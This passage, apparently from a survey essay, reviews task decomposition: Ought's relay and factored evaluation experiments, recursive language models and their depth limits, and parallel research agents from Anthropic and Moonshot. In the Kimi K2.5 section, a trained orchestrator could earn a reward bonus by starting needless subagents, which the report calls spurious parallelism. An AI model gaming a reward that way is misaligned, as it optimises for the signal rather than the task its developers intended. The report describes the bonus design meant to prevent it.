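In the discussion of the write-up, one player said that some problems came with a ten-page document and no clear next step. In a few cases, he spent all ten minutes reading the problem and the earlier attempts.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a problem takes one person W minutes, and each relay player spends r of her ten minutes reading. She has 10 − r minutes left for useful work, so the relay needs at least

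W/(10 − r)

players. For a 60-minute problem, 2 minutes of reading means 8 players and 80 minutes in total. With 5 minutes of reading, the relay needs 12 players and two hours, and with 8 minutes it needs 30 players and five hours. If reading takes all ten minutes, the relay never finishes, however many people join. The notes also tend to grow as more people add to them, so a relay can slow down the longer it runs.

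Players reduced the reading by putting labels in square brackets and crossing out old ideas, so the next person could see what to skip. On one problem, several players used their turns to tidy the document and write clear next steps. A commenter suggested reserving one turn in every few for organising the notes, and a player replied that at least one group had written such a plan into its document. If one turn in three goes to tidying and this cuts the reading from 8 minutes to 4, the 60-minute problem needs 14 players instead of 30.

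More explanation does not always help, though. Goldhaber and Evans mention research in which people passed on advice about using a tool. Those who received a theory of how it worked sometimes did worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early.

The player made the most progress when he found a task he could do without understanding the whole problem. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, he read in the notes that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that in ten minutes.

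Bugs were much harder, because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the code. In the longest relay, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem without solving it. One line handled a number's first digit incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. After 13 attempts at another problem, the answer was off by only one hundred-millionth, which still counts as unsolved. By contrast, players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns, about as fast as one person might have.

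#### A chain cannot work in parallel

In a relay, the line of workers in Ought's taxonomy, each call to H starts from what the previous call left. A relay has no branches, so its critical path is as long as its total work. A relay of 41 ten-minute turns takes at least 410 minutes, even if all 41 players are available from the start.

Suppose a program needs three independent functions, and each takes two ten-minute turns to write. A relay would need six turns, or an hour, to write them. In a tree, three people could start at once and pass their work on after ten minutes, so the functions would be ready in 20 minutes. Somebody would still have to describe the functions beforehand and put them together afterwards, but the time saved grows with the number of independent parts.

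Relay players also didn't have to write self-contained questions, since the next person could read the original problem and all the notes. The relay therefore tests short turns more than it tests isolated workers. Goldhaber and Evans accept that the relay will be less relevant if a tree of self-contained subquestions turns out to be important.

The poor results had other causes besides the ten-minute limit. According to Ought, some players could not have solved these problems even without dividing the work. Players usually needed several turns to learn that setting up the next person's work could be more useful than trying to make as much progress as possible. They also didn't know one another, so they could not be confident that the code they inherited was right.

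Ought tried to address these problems by running relays with small teams. It later stopped working on the relay, and Goldhaber said the results did not settle much about factored cognition. He couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty.

### A judge who can read 650 characters

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers by splitting questions to having them judge existing answers. In Ought's example, the original task is to list the nouns in a sentence, and the new task is to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer. Ought had found that producing answers to interesting questions took extremely large trees, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a completed Sudoku.

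In the main experiment, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer for the website Pitchfork thought of an album. She could read at most 650 characters, which is too few for a whole review. Two experts who had read the whole review gave her different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to convince her of a plausible but wrong answer. She could ask them up to six questions before choosing. The experts were allowed to mislead her, but not to lie about quotes or where they came from in the review.

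The reading limit leaves the experts little room to argue their case. If everything the judge reads counts towards the 650 characters, the limit has to cover the root question, the experts' two answers and the answers to six further questions. Each answer can then be only about 70 characters long, so most of the evidence has to go into other workspaces.

For this reason, each question to the experts starts a new round with a different judge. Suppose the experts disagree about whether the reviewer finds an album boring. The first judge asks whether the reviewer praises more than two songs, and the experts again give opposite answers. A second judge, who sees only this question and the two answers, can ask for quotes about a third song. Once a judge can settle a small question from the quotes alone, the answer goes back to the judge who asked.

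The limit of six questions caps the branching factor but not the depth. If every judge asks all six questions, the first three levels below the root contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. Each needs answers from both experts and at least one visit from a judge.

The tree still unfinished after two months had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, or about four and a half assignments per question including the root. Ought called this tree an extreme example, but still needed more trees to finish before it could tell whether a strategy worked. It therefore introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on one path to explore and accept each other's answers elsewhere. With six questions per judge and three levels, this reduces the 258 subquestions to 18, but a wrong answer outside the chosen path goes unchallenged.

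By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week in total on Ought's experiments. Ought had expected participants to discover good strategies by playing repeatedly, but many of their strategies relied on the rules of the game or the style of Pitchfork reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies intensively rather than now and then, and that a background in probability and logic would help. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question and let the malicious expert win, so Ought began giving the same task to several people and combining their answers.

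Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and it gave no accuracy figures for the Pitchfork game. One strategy from the game was to ask each expert at the start for a complete argument in a standard format, and then check its parts. Ought's last experiment in the series used a similar arrangement.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought published the results in 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The experiment used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. The same expert then built an argument for the claim, and another expert chose quotes that counted against it.

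Ought prepared three versions of each argument:

| Version | What judges saw |
|---|---|
| Depth 0 | Only the claim |
| Depth 1 | The claim, with up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of opposing quotes |
| Depth 2 | One step each: either the claim with its subclaims and opposing quotes, or one subclaim with quotes for and against it |

Arguments at depth 2 averaged 4.2 steps, usually one from the subclaims to the main claim and about three from quotes to subclaims. Nobody could add more questions, so the experiment avoided the endless trees of the Pitchfork game.

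Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. A judge working on the main claim had to assume the subclaims were true. Each step in the 49 arguments that Ought analysed had at least four judges.

Ought then combined the judges' estimates for each step using two settings. The first is a percentile, which determines how much weight sceptical judges receive. If four people answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The second is a threshold that the combined estimate must exceed for the step to pass. An argument passes only if all its steps pass.

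### How accurate the judges were

Ought mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims. For each depth, it looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true. The best settings gave these results:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
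| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When Ought made them choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The quotes and subclaims therefore gave people useful information. But even at depth 2, the method rejected more than half of the true claims, and a judge who rejected every claim without reading anything would have been right 51% of the time.

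Adding a second level of argument raised the number of judgements per argument from 7 at depth 1 to about 32 at depth 2, but the results do not show a significant difference between the two. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text, because the step from subclaims to the main claim allowed 400 characters of subclaims in addition to 200 of opposing quotes. This gave the longer arguments a slight advantage unrelated to their structure.

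Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, so the table probably overstates how well the method would work on new claims. Small changes in the settings changed the results a lot. Accuracy at depth 2 was 67% with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, but 55% with the median judgement and a threshold of 75%. The share of accepted claims that were true fell from nine in ten to six in ten.

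The settings mattered so much because judges often gave very different estimates for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including many where the claim was false. A low percentile helped because it gave more weight to the few judges who had noticed a problem. Of the 25 false claims, 9 had at least one step with a 25th-percentile estimate below 25%, while only 1 of the 24 true claims did.

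### What caused the mistakes

To study individual mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed.

Some mistakes came directly from the limit on quotes. One false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which could easily describe teenagers. The full review makes clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But this evidence was scattered across the review, and the other expert could not fit enough of it into 200 characters. In some cases like this, a quote of 300 characters would have been enough.

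The limit also made some true claims hard to support. A reviewer may describe several scenes in a way that makes a film sound good without saying so, and no short quote conveys the effect of the whole passage. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 cases in which a true claim failed.

Other mistakes had more to do with the rules for arguing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this gap in the argument. The opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotes from the review, which could not be used to say that the argument lacked evidence.

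Judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed. Ought also considered the individual steps too complicated in eight of the nine. A larger text allowance might not have helped much, since the judges missed a problem in the text they already had.

The experts' mistakes in choosing claims, subclaims or quotes also contributed to 8 of the 12 cases in which a true claim failed, and in 5 of the 12 it was unclear whether the claim was true. Better checking before the experiment could have prevented many of these errors without changing the reading limit.

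Several causes often applied to the same argument, so these counts do not show what share of the errors came from the limits. A comparison group of ordinary participants who read the whole review would have helped. If they had disagreed almost as much as the judges did, the limits would probably not have been the main problem. Ought believed the disagreement showed that the task was not clear enough, and suggested trying simpler arguments first, such as ones about arithmetic. It had also changed the instructions slightly during the experiment.

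Some features of the experiment may have made the method look better than it is. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose and were instructed to choose claims that suited arguments of depth 2. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements from people who said earlier steps had influenced them.

### Larger trees and the end of the experiments

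Ought called the method "brittle in its current form", even for arguments with only a few steps. It expected larger trees, better guidelines and more kinds of evidence to improve the results. For example, the opposing expert could explain what was missing from an argument by making her own claim and supporting it with quotes. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would handle more claims than trees of depth 2, and that the method would eventually work for whole collections of books.

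Larger trees would help with evidence that doesn't fit into a few short quotes, but because every step must pass, they also make a sound argument more likely to fail. Suppose each step of a sound argument has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others. An argument with 4 steps then passes 66% of the time, but one with 40 steps passes only about 1.5% of the time. To get back to 66%, judges would have to be right about each step nearly 99% of the time. Larger trees therefore help with true claims only if the individual steps become much easier to judge. False claims are also more likely to fail in a large tree, because it has more steps where somebody might spot a weakness.

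Ought did not go on to test this with human judges. It had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, shortly before publishing the results, and it turned to building Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters. The next entries in Ought's list of factored cognition resources, from September 2022, are a tutorial and a Python library for programs that combine many calls to a language model.

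## Recursive language models: limits on depth

When language models do the work, a subquestion can cost less than a cent and a worker is always available to answer it. This makes deep trees affordable, so researchers can test whether more levels improve the answers. The main tests use a design that *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced.

A recursive language model, or RLM, is designed to answer questions about inputs too long for a model to read in one go. GPT-5's context window, the amount of text it can take in, is limited to 272,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and answers often get worse well before that point. An RLM stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The root model writes code that searches the variable, cuts it into parts and sends some of them to other model calls. Like a worker with one of Ought's pointers, the root model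 can pass on text it has never read.

### One run, step by step

In one run, GPT-5 received 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens and had to name the winner of the beauty pageant at the thirteenth anniversary of a town festival named after a vegetable stew.

1. The system loaded the documents into the Python session. GPT-5 saw the question, the length of the input and instructions for getting at it, but none of the documents.
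2. GPT-5 wrote code to search for words such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", along with a few dishes and places that it guessed might be the right ones. The search took a fraction of a second and turned up a promising passage.
3. GPT-5 sent that passage to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, which named Maria Dalmacio as the likely winner.
4. GPT-5 made two more calls, one to confirm the year and the anniversary from the article and one to extract the winner's first and last names.
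5. It marked the name as its final answer, which ended the run.

The answer was correct and the run cost 7.9 cents. Three subquestions were enough because code had already found the right document.

Other questions depend on almost every line of the input. For these, the root model can write a loop that sends the lines in batches to other calls, stores the replies and counts them. A short loop can send thousands of subquestions, even with a depth limit of 1.

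### What stops a run

With a depth limit of 0, the root model can run code but can't call other models. With a limit of 1, it can ask subquestions, which a model answers directly. With a limit of 2 or more, a model answering a subquestion can get its own Python session and ask further subquestions. Once a branch reaches the limit, a request for another session becomes an ordinary model call.

The default limit on recursion depth is 1. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), which reproduces some of the original paper's experiments, notes that the original paper used this default and left deeper recursion to future work. A later revision of the original paper compares limits from 0 to 3.

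In the basic procedure, a run ends only when the root model marks an answer as final. The context window limits the number of turns, because each turn adds text to it. If every turn added 2,000 tokens, GPT-5 would have room for 136 turns, but it could start any number of calls in each turn.

Models sometimes fail to recognise that they have finished. In one run that cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder, an open model for programming, had to list pairs of users who met a condition. By the end of its first step, it had stored a complete list in a variable. It then checked the list, tried to submit it in the wrong way, and repeated the whole labelling process several times with new calls. When the system finally prompted it for an answer, it gave a wrong one without using the stored list.

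All calls in these experiments were blocking. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the time in the slowest runs to blocking, and suggest that a time limit could end such runs early.

### Accuracy and cost

The researchers used four sets of questions. CodeQA contains questions about large collections of code. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model receives 1,000 documents, a few of which contain the answer. In OOLONG, it has to classify almost every line of the input and then report a total or a comparison. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to list every pair of users whose lines meet some condition, and missing and wrong pairs both lower the score.

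These are the results for GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini answering the subquestions. The brackets give the average cost per question and its standard deviation.

| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 24.0 ($0.13 ± $0.07) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14 ± $0.02) | 0.1 ($0.16 ± $0.10) |
| Limit 0 | 58.0 ($0.18 ± $0.56) | 88.0 ($0.44 ± $0.90) | 36.0 ($0.37 ± $0.42) | 43.9 ($0.69 ± $1.16) |
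| Limit 1 | 62.0 ($0.11 ± $0.10) | 91.3 ($0.99 ± $1.22) | 56.0 ($0.43 ± $0.85) | 58.0 ($0.33 ± $0.20) |
| Limit 2 | 66.0 ($0.15 ± $0.30) | 92.0 ($0.55 ± $0.69) | 56.5 ($1.10 ± $3.25) | 65.5 ($0.33 ± $0.44) |
| Limit 3 | 58.0 ($0.15 ± $0.27) | 92.0 ($0.51 ± $0.54) | 58.0 ($0.51 ± $0.54) | 76.0 ($0.39 ± $0.32) |

A single call fails on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit into the context window, and some CodeQA inputs are also too long. Most of the improvement on both comes from keeping the input outside the model, since the version without subquestions already scores 58 and 88. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64 and 94 when the researchers gave it the input as a file, slightly better than the RLM with a limit of 1.

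Subquestions help more when the model has to understand every line. On OOLONG, the version without subquestions did worse than a single call. Code can count labels, but the model first has to decide whether a question like "What is a tonne?" asks for a number or a definition, and keyword search does this poorly.

Raising the depth limit above 1 made a large difference only on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose from 58 to 76. That set has just 20 questions. On OOLONG, which has 50, raising the limit from 1 to 3 improved the score by the equivalent of one question.

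Raising the depth limit did not consistently raise the cost. On BrowseComp-Plus, the average cost fell from $0.99 at a limit of 1 to $0.51 at a limit of 3. The variation between runs is a bigger problem for anyone setting a budget. On OOLONG at a limit of 2, the standard deviation was about three times the average, so a few runs were far more expensive than the rest. For example, one run at $24 and 49 at $0.64 each would produce roughly that ratio. Zhang and colleagues found that the median run with a limit of 1 was cheaper than the median single call, although the average was higher. A spending cap on each run would therefore leave most runs unaffected and save a lot on the rest.

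### Does more depth make the answers worse?

Wang tested two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, with 20 questions in each condition. The easier task was to find a phrase hidden in a long, unrelated text. Both models answered all 20 correctly in a single call. As an RLM, DeepSeek answered 17 correctly with a depth limit of 1 and 14 with a limit of 2. Kimi answered 18 correctly with either limit.

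DeepSeek's average time on this task rose from 3.6 seconds for a single call to 89.3 seconds at a depth limit of 1 and 344.5 seconds at a limit of 2. Its token use fell from 25,200 at limit 1 to 20,100 at limit 2, so a larger volume of text does not explain the delay. Wang blames crashes and long series of sequential calls. In an OOLONG run, DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes writing out and rechecking its classification of the lines. In a search run, it had to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics.

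Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". The OOLONG scores from both studies make the picture less simple:

| Model | Single call | Limit 1 | Limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

A depth limit of 2 lowered Qwen3-Coder's score by 22 points but didn't lower GPT-5's, so the effect clearly depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues point to Qwen3-Coder's syntax errors. It often writes code that doesn't run, and at greater depth the workers below it can make the same mistakes in their own sessions.

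But syntax errors can't be the whole explanation, because the same model's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 44.7 to 68.0 when the depth limit went from 1 to 2. The task matters too. An OOLONG question needs only one level, because other calls classify the lines and code counts the results. A second level adds little except opportunities for error. In a search through 1,000 documents, a worker with its own Python session can search its share of them, which may be why the extra level helped there.

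The limit itself is the least likely cause of the difference in answers, because a model with a limit of 3 could behave exactly as it would with a limit of 1. The experiments therefore measure the effect of letting a model go deeper, along with slightly different instructions. They don't measure the effect of actually using more levels. When the lower limit gives better answers, it is probably because it removes the choice of whether to go deeper, which the model would have made badly.

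Wang's results are also weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The difference between 17 and 14 correct answers out of 20 could easily be chance, and DeepSeek's eight-point loss on OOLONG amounts to less than two questions. DeepSeek scored zero in a single call because it wrote long explanations instead of the short answers the scoring required. According to Wang's notes, it had found the answers, so part of its gain from recursion may come only from better formatting. Wang also used inputs of about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens, compared with 131,000 in the original OOLONG test. Zhang and colleagues found that recursion consistently helped GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens.

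### Taking the choice away from the model

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, have a fixed program do the splitting. Their system, λ-RLM, uses a small set of tested operations such as split, filter and combine. The model reads only the pieces at the bottom of the tree, and a planner works out the depth before the run begins:

d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉

Here n is the length of the input, k is the number of pieces in each split, τ is the maximum size of a piece that goes to the model, and the brackets mean rounding up. With an input of a million tokens, ten pieces per split and a maximum piece size of 10,000 tokens, the tree has two levels and 100 pieces at the bottom. With five pieces per split, the tree has three levels and 125 pieces at the bottom.

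Kennaway suggests that every subquestion should be "smaller" than its parent, and one way to measure size is by length. Requiring each subquestion to be shorter guarantees that the tree ends and gives the number of calls in advance, but it suits only tasks where splitting the question means dividing a text.

Across four kinds of task and nine models, λ-RLM was more accurate than the standard RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons, and it was 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast. The weakest models gained the most accuracy, 21.9 points on average, which fits the idea that weaker models lose accuracy by managing the work badly. But the comparisons don't isolate the effect of depth, because the fixed operations also change how the system divides texts and combines answers.

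A budget can leave the model free to choose while still limiting the total. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, separate a controller, which decides what to do next, from the workers that do it. Both use the same budget of model calls. If b is the budget at the start of a cycle, c the controller's calls and w the workers' calls, then

b_next = b − c − w

When the budget runs out, the system has to submit one of the answers it already has. The controller first lists possible next steps without being given the remaining budget, so that it doesn't leave out steps that would use a lot of it, and then weighs them against what is left.

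The controller goes through four stages in each cycle, and each stage needs at least one call. With a single worker call, a cycle takes at least five calls, so a budget of 10 allows at most two cycles and a budget of 100 at most 20. Consistent with this, Dahal and colleagues found that the planning could do harm when budgets were small. With 100 calls for reasoning tasks and 1,200 for large programming tasks, the planning raised average scores by 3.6 to 4.2 points over an agent that chose each action in a single step. However, their budget counts only calls, so two runs with equal budgets can differ greatly in tokens, money and time.

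### Splitting only the difficult parts

Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues (2025) describe a different rule in *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts*. Their system, AGoT, first asks a model for a few smaller problems, which form a layer. A model then decides whether each problem is complex. The system answers simple problems immediately and gives complex ones layers of their own. It uses the answers from one layer to write the next, so a complex problem can delay everything after it. Problems in the same layer don't have to wait for one another.

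In one example, the question was how far away a quasar is, given the light that reaches Earth. The model split the question into three smaller problems and judged one of them, an analysis of the light and the distance, to be complex. The system solved that problem in a nested set of steps, combined the three answers in a new problem, which it also judged complex, and then gave the correct distance.

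AGoT allows one level of nesting, three layers and three problems per layer, so the complexity check can't make the tree grow forever. The main question can lead to at most nine problems, and each of those to nine more, for a total of 90. Adding a final answer for the main question and for each of the nine nested sets brings the maximum to 100. Pandey and colleagues chose these limits as a reasonable balance between computing time and performance and don't claim they are the best.

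Most tests of AGoT used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On difficult science questions with the answer options in random order, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 49.5%. On the 20 hardest puzzles in a set where players combine four numbers to make 24, the number solved rose from two to ten. The gains are less clear on questions about Wikipedia text and tables. When another model judged whether answers had the same meaning as the expected ones, accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, but the share that matched the expected wording exactly fell from 55% to 45%.

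AGoT marked a larger share of problems as complex in the number puzzles than in any other task, so its complexity check responds to the kind of task. But the main comparisons are with other methods. Measuring the value of the check would also require versions of AGoT that expand every problem or none.

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) introduces DOLORES, an agent that decides how to break down each task afresh. A model writes a short program with three kinds of step: ordinary code, a direct question to a model, and a call to DOLORES itself. For example, to count the tie-breaks in a list of volleyball scores, the program could call DOLORES to work out how to recognise one, then use code to count the scores that match. That call might look up the official rules and test several patterns before it returns.

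The model that writes the program decides whether to split a problem. Its instructions contain sample decompositions based on people's descriptions of how they would solve similar tasks. The aim is to keep splitting until each direct question is easy enough for one model call. But the definition of DOLORES has no depth limit or budget. A model that passed on a reworded version of its task could restart the tower of Hughs, so an implementation also needs a cap.

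On four sets of difficult questions, DOLORES beat the strongest competing method by 24.8% on average. Its developers found that other systems often gave too much work to one call, which then stopped early or made things up. Wang saw the opposite failure, in which models split and checked too much. Good examples may help with both problems, because they encourage a model to divide its work and also show it which divisions are useful.

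### Lessons for human workers

Zhang and colleagues also found that advice on how to divide a problem can matter a great deal. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% in a single call and 50.6% as an RLM with a depth limit of 1. Adding written advice raised the RLM's score to 65.6%. The advice was to list self-contained subquestions first, note which depend on which, answer all the ready ones together, and check each answer before using it elsewhere. Similar advice without recursion reduced the overall score to 28.6%. On the mathematics problems, recursion without advice lowered the score from 26% to 5.6%, and advice raised it to 32%. These results fit Ought's experience that people need time and guidance to learn to split questions well.

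The low price of a model call does not carry over to human workers. In an OOLONG run with 3,182 questions to classify, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that makes a separate call for each question. One step of that run used 382 calls, yet the whole run cost 38 cents. Giving 3,182 people 90 seconds each to classify one question would take about 80 hours of labour and, at Turkomatic's ten cents a task, cost $318.

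Zhang and colleagues had to discourage needless calls even though calls were quick and easy to make. They added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions to put as much text as reasonable into each call, because without it the model would make thousands of calls for basic tasks. GPT-5 typically made about ten in similar cases. A person who has to write every subquestion and wait for someone to pick it up has more reason to avoid needless ones.

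Trees of human workers may also need more depth than these results suggest. In an RLM, code can combine thousands of answers instantly, so one level of subquestions is often enough. A person with 15 minutes can't read 3,182 answers. If each worker can combine 30, the tree needs three levels of workers to combine them all. The first level has 107 workers, who combine the individual answers. Four more combine those results, and the root worker combines the last four.

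*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if the depth is fixed and each worker can hold only a limited amount of text, a wider tree can do more work but has no more working memory. This is because depth-first order keeps only a few workspaces open at once.

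## Parallel research agents: how many to start and when to wait

If one level of subquestions is enough, the main choices are how many workers to start and how long to wait for them. These choices matter a lot for AI research assistants, because web searches are slow and nobody knows in advance how many a question needs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such assistant, Claude's Research feature. A lead agent splits the user's question among subagents, which search at the same time.

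### The lead agent's loop

A run goes through these steps:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan in a separate memory, because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several subagents and gives each a research task.
3. Each subagent searches, judges what it has found and decides what to search for next.
4. The subagents return their findings. The lead agent combines them and decides whether it needs more. If so, it starts further subagents or changes its plan.
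5. Once it has enough, a separate agent finds the passages that support each claim and adds citations.

The loop normally ends when the lead agent decides in step 4 that it has enough information. In early versions, lead agents often judged this poorly. Anthropic saw agents carry on after they had sufficient results and search endlessly for sources that did not exist. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question.

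### Written rules for effort

Anthropic concluded that agents struggle to judge how much effort a question needs, so it added guidelines on effort to their instructions.

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls per agent | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 | 20–60 |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No set number | No set number |

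If 50 subagents made only three calls each, a simple question would take 150 calls instead of at most 10.

The lead agent still has to estimate the difficulty before any agent has searched, as the asker does under Christiano's rule. But it only has to choose among three types of question, which is easier than naming a number of operations. These rules are only advice, so a model that misreads them can start as many subagents as the software allows, whereas a worker under Christiano's rule can't ask another question once it has no operations left. The rules also set no maximum for complex research, where a mistake would waste the most computation.

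More subagents are useful only if they do different things. At first, Anthropic let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Ought's isolated workers needed self-contained questions for a similar reason.

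The lead agent also needs room in its context for the subagents' reports. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of the company's advice, puts a typical report at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Ten such reports take up at most a tenth of a 200,000-token context, but a hundred could fill it. Anthropic suggests that subagents save long results as files and send the lead agent only a reference, which works like one of Ought's pointers.

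### What a team costs

In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, though these averages may come from different kinds of questions.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. For example, both were asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

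Anthropic says such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% improvement may therefore come more from the extra tokens than from dividing the work. But a single agent can't always use as many tokens, because its context fills up, while each subagent starts with an empty one.

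Anthropic recommends teams of agents only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost. It also warns against using a team when all the agents need the same context or when many parts of the task depend on one another. In 2025 it thought most programming tasks had fewer independent parts than research tasks.

### Waiting for the slowest subagent

Anthropic's early agents searched one step at a time. Anthropic then had the lead agent start three to five subagents at once, and had each subagent use at least three tools in parallel. These changes cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. A tenfold speedup is plausible, since five subagents running three searches each make 15 searches at once.

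However, the lead agent's calls were still blocking in June 2025, so it had to wait for each group of subagents to finish. While it waited, it couldn't redirect a subagent that was duplicating another's work, and one slow search could hold up the whole system.

Larger groups make a long wait more likely. Suppose a subagent normally takes 2 minutes, but has a 5% chance of getting stuck and taking 12. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of n subagents gets stuck is

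1 − 0.95ⁿ

and the average round looks like this:

| Subagents | Chance of a long wait | Average length of the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5 minutes |
| 3 | 14% | 3.4 minutes |
| 10 | 40% | 6.0 minutes |
| 50 | 92% | 11.2 minutes |

Starting 50 subagents for a simple question is therefore slow as well as expensive.

If the lead agent stopped waiting at a 4-minute deadline, a round with ten subagents would take 2.8 minutes on average instead of 6.0. It would lose an average of one answer every two rounds and continue without it, much as CrowdForge continues without a fact when a task expires. Nine answers may be good enough for a survey of ten companies' prices, but a missing answer would leave a gap in a list of every board member.

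Limiting calls per subagent also shortens the longest wait, so the rule of 10 to 15 calls for comparisons saves time as well as tokens. The limit helps less if a single call hangs. Anthropic saves checkpoints so that subagents that fail can resume from where the error occurred.

With asynchronous calls, the lead agent could read the first findings while other subagents were still searching, and start new subagents in response. Anthropic expected this to be worth the trouble as models took on longer tasks. But the system would have to keep the agents' information consistent and stop errors from spreading between them. For example, if a subagent corrects a figure after others have used the wrong one, the system has to find and redo their work.

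### Training a model to divide its work

A written rule treats all comparisons alike, whether they concern two phones or two tax systems. Moonshot AI instead trained a model to decide when to divide a task. In its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the lead agent is called an orchestrator and has one tool for creating subagents with particular roles and another for assigning them tasks.

In one example, a user asked for a web page about a complete playthrough of a video game, recorded in 32 videos totaling 24 hours. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one for each video. After reading their notes, it started nine more to extract short clips.

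Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The final answer alone doesn't show which subagents did well, so training them at the same time as the orchestrator would have made it hard to tell which behaviour to reward.

Rewarding only the final answer causes a problem that Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. If it divides tasks badly at first, it may score better by working alone, and then it never gets the practice it needs to divide them well. Moonshot therefore added two bonuses:

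reward = λ₁ × bonus for starting subagents + λ₂ × bonus for finished subtasks + score for the result

The first bonus encourages the orchestrator to try parallel work, but the orchestrator can also earn it by starting subagents for no reason, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second bonus discourages this by rewarding completed subtasks, but can't prevent it entirely because subagents can also complete trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights of both bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result.

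#### Counting the longest chain

Moonshot also limited the orchestrator's critical steps, its version of the critical path. A run consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents, and the stage lasts as long as the slowest of them:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The total is 63 steps, but only 41 are critical. If two subagents split the 40-step task equally, the number of critical steps falls to 21, while the total stays at 63. Adding another subagent that takes five steps doesn't lengthen the longest chain, so the number of critical steps stays the same.

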